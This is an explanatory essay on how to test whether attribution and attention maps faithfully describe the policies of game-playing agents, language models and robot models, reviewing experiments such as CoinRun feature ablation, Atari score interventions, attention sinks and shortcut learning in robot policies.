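CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. Two grey squares in the corner of the frame show the character's velocity. One ranges from black for full speed left to white for full speed right, and the other from black for full speed down to white for full speed up. Without the squares, the network described here could not tell whether the character is rising or falling, because it has no memory and sees only a single 64-by-64 frame.

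A network trained on freshly generated levels for about 2 billion steps failed roughly 1 level in 200. Its developers then trained a network of the same design on a fixed set of 100 levels. The new network's value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained. The features behind that estimate responded to irrelevant background objects, which the network apparently used as a clock, much like the timer in Sonic.

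The developers' diversity hypothesis holds that a network will usually form features people can understand at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies where objects are, but draws them from a small set of pictures. The developers found understandable features in the layer that locates objects, while lower layers seemed to contain memorised arrangements of colour. They expected such features to require varied data because training does not favour general features when a network can memorise instead. They claimed only that varied data often lead to understandable features, not that they always do.

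To test the idea, they chose seven different numbers of levels and trained two networks on each number. Two researchers rated eight features per network without being told how many levels it was trained on. The figures below are averages over the networks and, for the ratings, over both researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
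| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99 percent of its own training levels, so no problem was visible in training performance. The ratings are much less reliable than the completion rates. For networks trained on 100 levels, the ratings ranged from 4 to 53 percent, depending on the researcher and the network. The developers report that raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how smooth the value estimate was, and that the raters stopped once the trend seemed clear. The developers call the hypothesis highly unproven.

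The rating rule is also a problem because it measures plausibility. A feature scored well if it kept to the same kind of object and its weight made sense, and weight on background objects counted as not making sense. If a network really does use background objects to keep time, a perfectly faithful map of it gets a bad rating. So the table is better evidence that networks trained on few levels use odd cues than that their maps are wrong.

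### Cutting a feature out of the network

The CoinRun developers also checked a map by intervention. They had found a direction v in the activity of one layer that seemed to stand for buzzsaws, which kill the character on contact. They edited the next layer's weights so that they first multiplied the activity by

P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes whatever lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They did the same for enemies moving left, and ran every version on 10,000 levels. As a reference, they also ran the original network with the buzzsaws made invisible.

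| Cause of failure | Original | Buzzsaw edit | Left-moving enemy edit | Invisible buzzsaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% | 32.20% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% | 0.05% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% | 0.05% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit caused buzzsaw deaths and almost nothing else, which is strong evidence that the label was right. The other edit increased deaths from right-moving enemies, which is less surprising given that enemies can turn around. But the buzzsaw edit caused only about 39 percent as many extra deaths as making buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

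### Changing the game instead of the picture

Most attribution methods alter pixels without changing the game that produced them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) sort interventions by what changes besides the pixels.

| Intervention | Game state changes | Concept under test changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | No | Adding faint noise to the frame |
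| Semantics-preserving | Yes | No | Mirroring the layout across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Teleporting the agent |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention alters more than the experimenter intended. The same action can fall in different rows for different questions. For example, moving an enemy preserves the number of enemies but changes the danger.

Atrey and colleagues examined how often researchers test the explanations they draw from saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to make claims about game-playing agents, 46 claims in all. Forty claims went beyond what the map marked and tried to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with any further experiment. One of the three concerned an agent that seemed to have memorised its route in Ms. Pac-Man. In a simple test, the experimenters put an extra pellet right beside the route, and the agent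 went past without eating it, which is strong evidence for the claim.

Some of the other claims could not have been tested as written. Atrey and colleagues quote one about a diver in the game Seaquest that the agent had supposedly "misunderstood as an enemy", and ask what observation could count against it. They recommend a fixed form for such claims, with three parts that can each be shown false separately: a set of concepts is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.

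For their own experiments they used ToyBox, a rewritten set of Atari games that draws each frame from object positions the experimenter can set. They trained convolutional agents without memory on Breakout and Amidar, and computed maps in three ways: from gradients, by blurring, and by masking whole objects with the background colour.

### The Breakout tunnel

Breakout agents are known for digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks and sending the ball behind it. In one frame, Atrey and colleagues' attribution maps were bright around the tunnel, which fits the usual explanation that the agent aims for it. If the agent does aim for it, the attribution should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks alone, then the bricks, ball and paddle together, and the same pattern did not appear around the new tunnel in either case. Shifting the bricks to the left weakened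 the attribution on the tunnel, and shifting them to the right strengthened it.

They concluded that much of the weight was due to the tunnel's location, not just the tunnel itself. This refutes the claim that the map reveals a general concept of a tunnel in the agent, though the agent may still aim at tunnels in the place where it usually digs them. The experiment measured only the map, not how often the ball went towards the moved tunnel, so we can't tell whether the agent ignores unfamiliar tunnels or the map fails to mark them.

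### A score that mattered and a map that missed why

In Amidar, the agent must cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps often marked the displayed score about as strongly as the agent's character. Because the game is deterministic, Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to look up its next move. They changed the displayed score in four ways and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps. The last three columns give the correlation between the change in reward and the change in weight on the score.

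| Displayed score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number from 1 to 200, redrawn every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

Reward changed under all four, usually because the agent died early, but Atrey and colleagues single out only the two disordered scores as making the agent play worse. The weight on the score followed nearly the same course as in a normal game. The largest correlation in the table is 0.29, so the change in one quantity accounts for at most about 8 percent of the variation in the other.

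The paper's main text describes the object-masking correlations as insignificant for all but one intervention, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This discrepancy hardly affects the argument, because the correlations are weak.

Corrupting the score got the agent killed, so the agent did depend on it, and dismissing the map's weight on the score as noise would have been wrong. However, the map did not show how the agent used the score.

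A simple lookup-table agent shows why. Suppose a score of 40 raises its logit for "up" by 2, a score of 90 raises its logit for "left" by 2, and a blank score raises neither. The blur-map formula, half the squared distance between the logits, gives ½ · 2² = 2 when the display correctly reads 40. If an experimenter changes the display to 90, the agent turns left into an enemy, but the formula still gives ½ · 2² = 2. The map measures only the effect of erasing the score, which is equally large in both cases.

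It is still a guess that the agent uses the score to look up its moves. A frozen score is as useless for this as a random one, so an agent that relied purely on lookup should have played about equally badly with both. Perhaps sudden jumps in the digits disturb the network in some other way. One could test this by showing the agent the score from 100 steps earlier, which changes smoothly, and checking whether it repeats the moves from that point.

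### Enemies near and far

The third experiment tested a pattern that seemed obvious, that enemies closer to the agent get more weight. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and weight for each of Amidar's five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies nearer or farther by hand. If the pattern is real, the correlations in the table should be clearly negative.

| Enemy | Masking, as observed | Masking, enemy moved | Blur, as observed | Blur, enemy moved |
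|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

Atrey and colleagues read this as showing no substantial relation. In the blur maps from ordinary play, however, all five enemies got somewhat more weight when they were nearer. This pattern largely vanished when the experimenters moved the enemies, so it was probably produced by something else that goes with a nearby enemy, perhaps the agent's position in the maze. Enemy 1 may be an exception, with a p-value of 0.01 and the largest sample, but one such result in ten tests is weak evidence.

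This experiment, too, tests the attribution map rather than the agent. It also used Manhattan distance, horizontal plus vertical, which ignores the maze walls. An enemy two steps away in an unconnected passage is no threat, so even an agent that avoids enemies very well could ignore it.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for establishing explanations. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (June 2026), Maier, Bayer and Krauss still described explanations of Atari agents as lacking a ground truth. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that supports gradients and reproduces the memory and screen exactly on all 64 games they tried. An experimenter can therefore run the original game and trace a pixel back to the bytes that produced it. This removes any doubt about what the score display is, but it doesn't provide a ground truth for the policy,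 which is still a trained network that nobody has fully decoded.

### When methods disagree about a display

Attribution methods also disagree about how much weight some on-screen displays receive. Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents on each of three custom versions of Pong and added up the weight on each object. Gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring all gave the agent's displayed score considerably more weight than layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did. The researchers suggest that the blurrier maps spread weight onto nearby objects. For example, when the paddle is near the top wall, some of its weight lands on the score above it. The same three methods put more than 60 percent of their weight on the background, so some spreading is plausible. But LRP tends to copy the picture, and nobody changed the score in this custom Pong to check which methods were right.

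In Breakout, they did make such a change. They recoloured the bricks, or the score display and the wall above it, and compared average reward over ten episodes:

Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before

DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from a stored buffer of past play, had about 60 percent of their weight on the bricks. Recolouring the bricks brought their Δr close to −1, which is almost complete failure. A2C and PPO had about 20 percent of their weight on the bricks, and recolouring the bricks made no difference. Changing the score and wall had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms.

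This is about the best result for maps in the literature on games, because differences in weight predicted which agents would fail. SmoothGrad, however, had given the bricks more weight than the other methods did for A2C and PPO agents, and those agents didn't react to the new colour. The extra weight was therefore misleading about brick colour, though the agents might still respond to where the bricks are.

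Agreement between networks' maps cannot replace a test of whether a policy depends on the inputs they mark. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, found that blur maps of PPO agents trained from five random starts had an average correlation of 0.92, whereas sparse pixel subsets failed to carry over between image classifiers. But the maps come from blurring the same frames, and strong edges may attract weight whatever the network has learned. Even maps from untrained networks correlated at 0.17 with where expert players looked, compared with 0.32 after training.

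Guo and colleagues also give a reason why weight on a display need not be a mistake. The discount factor γ sets how much an agent values later reward, with a point k steps away counting γ^k times as much as a point now. At γ = 0.9, a point 100 steps away counts for almost nothing, and the Breakout map focused on the ball. At γ = 0.9999, that point counts 99 percent as much as a point now, and the map focused on the number of lives left. People rarely look at that counter, perhaps because they remember it, so human gaze would be a poor standard for judging whether the weight is a mistake.

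### Sensitive directions shared across games

Policies also react to patterns too faint to see. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, asked whether they have non-robust features like those that researchers had found in image classifiers. A direction v in pixel space counts as a high-sensitivity direction if adding a small multiple of it to every frame ruins the total reward R, while random noise r of the same size does not:

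E[R with εv added] ≪ E[R], but E[R with εr added] ≈ E[R]

Korkmaz computed a direction from a single frame and added it to every frame of a different episode or a different game. An impact of 0 means normal play, and 1 means the score the agent would get by always choosing the worst action.

| Game | New direction for each frame | One frame's direction, same game | Direction from another game | Random noise |
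|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Agents adversarially trained to resist changes to their inputs were still vulnerable to them. Directions computed from ordinary agents had an impact on these agents of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong.

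Korkmaz treats this sensitivity as evidence that the policy uses a hidden feature to choose an action if the corresponding direction pushes the policy towards that action in many different states. Without such a consistent push, the policy may still use the feature to choose different actions in different states. The share of changed choices that went to a single action was 71 percent in CrazyClimber, 35 percent in JamesBond and 19 percent in TimePilot.

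But the three-input policy described earlier passes this test without using any pattern. Its score is 2a + 10(b − c) − 1, and b always equals c in play. Raising b by 0.1 and lowering c by 0.1 adds 2 to the score, which sends the policy right in every state it can encounter. Yet b − c never varies in play, so it can't have guided any decision. Consistent pushes therefore show that the policy would react to a change, but not that the changed quantity carries information in the game.

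Transfer between games is harder to attribute to a quirk of one network. Korkmaz concludes that the games contain correlated non-robust features. That may be right, though a faint pattern from Pong is unlikely to help a policy choose which way to move in a game about climbing a building. The networks also shared a design and a training method, and either could produce a common weakness. Computing directions from untrained networks of the same design would help to separate these explanations.

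Random noise is also a lenient control. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) later found that ordinary changes to the frame do as much damage. Shifting the JamesBond frame by a single pixel had an impact of 0.87, and rotating the BankHeist frame by 1.4 degrees had an impact of nearly 1. The policy trained on frames that were never shifted or rotated, and it fails when they are, so this failure doesn't show that it "uses" a rotation of 1.4 degrees.

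This matters for every test that moves something on the screen, including the sliding bricks in Breakout. If moving the mountains in Enduro by two pixels disrupts the steering, the tester should also move something that shouldn't affect steering by two pixels before concluding that the policy depends on the mountains.

### One decision and a whole episode

JamesBond has the strangest result in Korkmaz's table. A fresh direction for each frame, chosen to change the action in that frame, had an impact of only 0.10, while one fixed direction had an impact of 0.61. The fresh directions changed the agent's choice in a different way each time, but the fixed one kept pushing it towards an action that stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. The fresh directions were therefore nearly harmless over the whole game, even though they were at least as disruptive frame by frame.

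A simple steering example shows how this happens. Suppose a car corrects a tenth of its distance from the middle of the lane at each step, while a change to its input pushes it 1 centimetre sideways. The car settles 10 centimetres off centre if the push is always to the left, but is typically only about 2.3 centimetres off if the direction is random at each step. A one-step test would give both changes the same score because each pushes the car 1 centimetre.

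Large one-step effects can also make no difference to play. CoinRun has three actions that do nothing, and a one-step test would count a switch from one to another as a completely different choice. Conversely, a change that flips the action in only 1 percent of frames looks negligible in a one-step test, but over 1,000 frames it will almost certainly flip at least one action, which in some games is enough to change the outcome.

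Another reason for disagreement is that the policy's actions determine what it sees next. After the first changed action, the altered episode and the normal one contain different frames, so directly comparing their actions mixes the effect of the altered pixels with the effect of being in a different game situation. Korkmaz (2022) separated the two by recording, at each step of the altered episode, what the agent would have done with the clean frame. In RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot, the agent chose each action from clean frames about as often as in a normal episode, so the altered pixels directly caused most of the difference. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, the choices from clean frames changed too, because the agent had reached unusual situations.

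Maps of the value estimate are even less directly related to the outcome. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) points out that Shapley values for a value estimate assume the agent will continue to see every feature while it acts. Actually hiding a feature could change the agent's actions and therefore the return. In CoinRun, a curved yellow-brown shape in the scenery, which the network apparently detected as a coin, raised its estimated chance of success from 95 to 98 percent for a single step. A value map that marked the shape would have been faithful to the estimate, even though the shape did not affect the agent's behaviour.

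So a one-step test is the right way to check whether a map describes a particular decision, but people who rely on the policy need a closed-loop test to find out whether the dependence matters to them. The two tests can give different results without either being wrong.

### Policies with memory

Atrey and colleagues warned that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, have since shown how serious the difficulty is. They built ten small games, each in a version where the current frame shows everything the agent needs and a version where some of it is hidden. For each past frame o_t, they measured its share of the total gradient of the final action values Q:

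δ(t) = Σ_a ‖∂Q(a)/∂o_t‖ / Σ_i Σ_a ‖∂Q(a)/∂o_i‖

In the fully visible versions, the last frame is sufficient, so nearly all the weight should fall at the end of the episode, but Wang and colleagues found it spread over the whole history for all seven kinds of memory they trained. A random-looking map of an old frame may therefore be correct about a policy that never learned to ignore old frames.

Gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes, but Wang and colleagues also found that frames unlike any in training could contaminate the memory and disturb the policy's choices far into the future. If a tester greys out the sky in every twentieth frame of an episode, and the memory keeps 95 percent of its content per step, 36 percent of each disturbance remains when the next one arrives. At the fifth greyed frame, the tester is measuring the reaction to that frame plus what is left of the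 four earlier disturbances.

Timing also makes these tests harder to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues shrank their agents' memory vectors by 1 percent at each moment of play and found that the effect in Pong and Breakout was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They noted that the policy might be most sensitive to *any* disturbance at that moment. To show that memory in particular matters then, one would have to disturb something else by a comparable amount in the same frames and find a smaller effect.

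To test a single decision, the tester can save the policy's memory from an undisturbed run, change one frame, record the action, and restore the saved memory before trying the next frame. To test a whole episode, the tester should make the change from the first frame, so that the memory matches the screen. Greydanus and colleagues' Enduro agent had a memory, so pasting in new mountains halfway through a race would create a mismatch between the screen and what the agent had seen earlier, and a swerve might be a reaction to that mismatch.

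## Language-model and robot policies

A language model is also a policy, because it maps the text so far to a probability for each possible next token. Its attribution maps also put weight on inputs that look random, such as a comma, a line break or the word "did". Maps for robot policies often mark a table edge or a corner of the camera image.

### Questions cut down to one word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method called input reduction. It uses the gradient to estimate how much the model's confidence would fall without each word, deletes the word with the smallest estimated drop, and repeats this until the next deletion would change the prediction. Carter and colleagues later used a similar method on pixels.

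One reading-comprehension model used a paragraph about Nikola Tesla to correctly answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was cut to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, about two words were left in each reduced question. People's scores fell from 81 on the full questions to 32 on the reduced ones. When people compared a reduced question with one shortened at random, they preferred each about half the time.

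The model may not have relied on "did", because it still had the paragraph, which may have contained only one likely answer. Replacing "did" with another word, or deleting the question, would test this. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to be unsure about nonsense. After they trained the models to be unsure about it, the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words and accuracy on normal questions hardly changed.

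### Weight on the first tokens

Many maps of language models show attention rather than attribution. Each layer of a transformer computes, for every position, a weighted average of information from the positions available to it. A softmax makes the weights add up to 1. An attention map shows these weights. It doesn't show how much the output would change without a token, because the values read from that token may be close to zero or later layers may discard them. By the middle of the network, a comma's position may also hold information about the whole sentence before it.

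Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, noticed that models put a great deal of attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, and called them attention sinks. To test whether the sinks mattered, they had Llama-2-13B predict a book of 65,000 tokens while keeping only 1,024 tokens in memory, and measured its perplexity, which is how uncertain the predictions are. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

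| Tokens in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The substitution test shows that the model still depends on having tokens at the start of the book thousands of words later, but hardly depends on what those tokens are. No removal test can show this, because removing a token takes away both its content and its position. On its own, the removal test suggests that the opening words themselves are essential.

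A token that carries almost no information can still matter because the softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the first token is like this and gets 90 percent of the attention, so that the other tokens contribute a tenth of their weighted average. If we delete the first token, the remaining weights rise to add up to 1 again, and the signal passed to the next layer becomes ten times as large, which never happened in training.

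This is probably not the whole explanation. Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model with a modified softmax that lets the weights add up to less than 1:

w_i = exp(x_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(x_j))

Such a model still had a perplexity of 29,214 without the first tokens, compared with 19.9 with just one of them, even though it shouldn't need a place to put unused attention. The effect also varies by model. Dropping the first tokens raised perplexity from 9.6 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B.

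MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* reports that OpenAI's models and widely used software libraries now include the attention-sink mechanism. Heavy attention on a first token is therefore expected and is poor evidence that the model uses the token's meaning.

### Punctuation and formatting

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation, articles and other common function words, which people usually regard as filler, consistently lowered accuracy. The loss was largest on a task where the relevant facts are scattered among up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. This is good evidence that the models depend on these tokens, but deletion also shortens the text and makes it unlike ordinary writing. Replacing each comma with a semicolon would help show whether the models depend on the comma itself or only on having a token in that position.

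*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the internal state of chosen tokens to zero. In layer 4 of GPT-2, performance stayed high when only the question mark was kept intact, but fell gradually as more of the other tokens were restored. It was also low when only the full stops were set to zero, even though the question mark was intact. So the question mark was sufficient by itself but not when other tokens were also present, and a single importance score for it would not show this.

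Code gives a counterexample. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) removed indentation, spaces or line breaks from programs before giving them to language models. GPT-4o's results varied by only 0.8 percent on average. Gemini 1.5 was more sensitive, and in some programming languages it did worse with one kind of formatting removed than with all of it removed. Both models are now old, but the difference between them suggests that a result about line breaks in one model may not hold for another.

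Unfamiliar input is less of a problem for the language model Steerling-8B, because Madsen and colleagues trained it with masked words. They report that it comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

### Attributions for internal features

Researchers also attribute outputs to features inside a language model. They often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed compared attribution scores for such features with the effects of changing the features.

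They gave GPT-2 Small sentences from film reviews and extracted 32,768 features from its seventh layer. They then trained probes to predict from the features whether a review was positive, and used three attribution methods to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. To measure the real effects, they set a feature to zero (ablation) or added to it (steering) and recorded the change in

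Δ = logit("wonderful") − logit("awful")

The table gives rank correlations between the attribution scores and the effects of steering, for 116 features and a probe with one hidden layer.

| Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × (input − baseline) | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two correlations of 0.28 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The methods correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80), so their agreement was not evidence that their attributions were correct for GPT-2.

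The failure on direction is less surprising than it looks. With a linear probe, where all three methods give identical scores, the averaged score for a feature is

probe weight × (average activity in the test sentences − average activity in the background sentences)

Both averages come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between them is close to zero and its sign is largely due to sampling noise. The plain weights of the linear probe, which don't have this problem, predicted the direction with a correlation of 0.41. Scores for individual sentences also predicted the direction better than averaged scores.

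A second difficulty is that the scores explain the probe, whereas Δ comes from GPT-2. A feature can help the probe recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 never uses it to choose a word. Measuring how the same interventions change the probe's output would show how much of the disagreement comes from the attribution methods.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, a changed feature outscored an unchanged one 79 percent of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only opinionated word, the figure fell to 52 percent, about chance, although Δ moved in the right direction in 77 percent of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect thinly over many features. Maps of internal features may therefore miss a decision that depends on something being absent.

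*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) sets a stricter standard for robot policies. It counts an internal feature as a mechanism only if injecting that feature has the expected effect on the robot's behavior.

### Copying the brake light

Many robots learn by imitation, which means predicting an expert's action from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings, the light predicts braking very well. A policy that learns to brake when the light is on will fit the recordings but fail on the road, because the light stays off until the car is already braking.

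Suppose the expert repeats the previous action in 95 percent of frames. A policy that copies the previous action is then 95 percent accurate on recordings, but it never starts to brake. Ordinary validation can't expose the problem, because the previous action predicts the expert's next action just as well in held-out recordings.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action as a number in a corner of the screen in three Atari games, including Pong and Enduro. In Pong, policies that saw the number predicted held-out expert actions better than policies that saw normal frames, but scored fewer points when they played. An attribution map that marked the number would have looked wrong, but it would have correctly shown an input the policy depended on. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving simulation in which a policy with access to the car's past positions predicted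 the expert better than one without it, but drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

Their remedy was to train one policy that could run with any combination of inputs switched off, then find the best combination by letting the policy act or by asking an expert about selected situations. This identifies the inputs a policy *should* use, which may differ from those an existing policy uses.

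*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) still called this family of failures an ongoing hazard, because each known case has needed its own fix or costly expert help. In the case it analyses, the policy can fit part of the demonstrations exactly by copying one of its inputs, so no amount of extra data would remove the shortcut.

### A robot that followed the camera angle

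Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one of these models, π0, on a real robot arm with two cameras. During training, one object and its instruction appeared only from viewpoint A, and another object and its instruction only from viewpoint B. When they swapped the pairing, the robot often ignored the instruction and did the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint.

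| Training data | Success with the pairing swapped |
|---|---|
| Two objects, each from one viewpoint | 20% |
| With a third object, seen from both viewpoints | 75% |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 55% |

Xing and colleagues did not produce attribution maps. But a viewpoint affects the whole image, so a faithful map of the first policy might well have marked the table edge and the wall as important.

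Their theory explains why large robot datasets encourage such shortcuts. Let u be the object and v the viewpoint, and measure how strongly they are linked by

2 · I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v))

where I is the information they share and H is the variety of each, both in bits. If the data come from two equal halves with no objects or viewpoints in common, the viewpoint reveals exactly which half a recording belongs to, so I is 1 bit. The formula then becomes 4 / (4 + C), where C is the total variety of objects and viewpoints within the halves. With one object and one viewpoint in each half, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally likely objects and four viewpoints in each half, C is 8 and the link falls to a third.

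However, the shared information is still 1 bit, so the camera still identifies the half. Adding something that both halves have in common weakens the shortcut more directly, as the third object did. More variety can even make a policy perform worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 in a simulation but gave each task its own viewpoint, another policy's success on new pairings fell to zero.

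### Background, gripper and robot arm

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) shows attention maps in which three robot policies put weight on the background and irrelevant objects, and treats this as shortcut learning. Its method trains the policies to increase the overlap between their attention and an expert's outline of the relevant area. This overlap measures plausibility, but a policy's attention can fall on the relevant area without its actions depending on what is there.

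Attention maps in *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) showed that, on long simulated household tasks, the policy π0.5 put 37 percent of its attention outside the robot and the relevant objects, and OpenVLA put 41 percent there. Shi and colleagues then covered parts of the camera image during whole episodes. With nothing covered, average success over four sets of tasks was 86.6 percent for π0.5 and 69.5 percent for OpenVLA. The table shows how many percentage points each policy lost when parts of the image were covered.

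| Part covered | Covered with | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Black | 25.3 | 30.0 |
| Background | Coarse mosaic | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Gripper | Background colour | 52.9 | 52.3 |
| Gripper | Black | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Whole robot | Black | 14.5 | 66.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude from the background result that the policies use the layout of the scene, which a mosaic preserves and black removes. But large black areas may also disrupt the policies by themselves. Pasting in the background of another scene, with the objects and robot unchanged, would help to distinguish these explanations. The gripper result is clearer. The gripper's position is still visible when it is blacked out, so the policies seem to need its position much more than its appearance.

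OpenVLA almost stopped working when the whole robot was black, but this doesn't mean the tasks require seeing the robot's surface. *Shadow* (2025) replaced the robot's pixels with a plain silhouette in both training and testing, and found no significant loss of performance in simulation or on real hardware. As in remove-and-retrain tests, a newly trained policy can manage without an input that an existing policy depends on.

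### Blocking the instruction

Shi and colleagues also blocked connections inside π0.5. The model first processes the images and the instruction together, and its action tokens then attend to the result. The table gives success rates over 200 episodes for the long tasks and for Goal, a set of ten tasks in the same scene that differ only in what the robot must do.

| Blocked | Long tasks | Goal |
|---|---|---|
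| Nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Actions reading the start and newline tokens | 57.5% | 97.5% |
| Actions reading the instruction | 86.0% | 97.0% |
| Exchange between images and instruction | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| That exchange, and actions reading any text | 71.5% | 10.5% |

On the long tasks, but not on the other three sets of tasks, two formatting tokens mattered more at the action stage than the instruction did. This looks like an attention sink, though nobody has checked by replacing those tokens with others. The instruction could be unnecessary at that stage because its content had already reached the image tokens.

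In the last two rows, blocking the exchange reduced success on the long tasks to zero, but blocking it and hiding the text together brought success back up to 71.5 percent. Hiding the text can't restore missing information, so the zero must come at least partly from a mismatch that disrupts the policy. It therefore doesn't show that the policy needs the exchange.

If the blocking was complete, the policy in the last row had no access to the instruction. It could still do most of the long tasks, presumably because their scenes differ enough to identify the task. On Goal, where the scene doesn't identify the task, it scored 10.5 percent, about what a policy would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. A map that puts weight on scenery in the long tasks could therefore be correct, since the policy can use the scenery instead of the instruction to identify the task.

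### Bright corners

The attribution maps in *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) highlight corners of the camera image that have nothing to do with the task. In one example, a robot turns a tap, and the map marks the gripper, the handle and the corners. Agrawal and colleagues think marking the corners is correct, because vision transformers are known to store information about the whole image in patches that contain little information of their own.

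They masked the top 10 percent of patches throughout each episode, choosing them again with each new observation. Over 50 simulated tasks, success was 18.8 percent, compared with 65.8 percent when they masked random patches. This is strong evidence for the map as a whole but little evidence about the corners, because masking the gripper and the handle might account for the entire difference. Another weakness of this control is that the random patches were scattered. *See like a Robot* (2026) used a better control for a different policy, moving a mask shaped like the robot and target to an irrelevant place. Success was 51.5 percent with the moved mask and 52.5 percent with scattered pixels masked, and it was lower than either when the mask covered the robot and target.

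Masking only the corners could mislead as a test, because Agrawal and colleagues' masks blank a patch before the first transformer layer, whereas the network would store its information there later. A blank corner might store it just as well, like the line breaks in Llama-2. Replacing the corner's internal state at the end of the vision encoder with the state from a different scene would test the explanation directly.

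The comparison with AGVP, an attention-based method, also depended on the test. Masking AGVP's top patches changed single predictions slightly more, but masking GRAF-VLA's caused more failures over whole episodes of the same tasks.

### Missing cues and wrong cues

*AutoFocus-IL* (2025) tested real robots with and without a confounding cue in view. A policy trained by plain imitation lifted a carrot in 5 of 10 attempts without the cue and 1 of 10 with it. A policy trained with maps of the relevant objects succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts in both conditions. The contrast is suggestive, but with only 10 attempts per condition, a difference as large as 5 against 1 would arise by chance about one time in seven.

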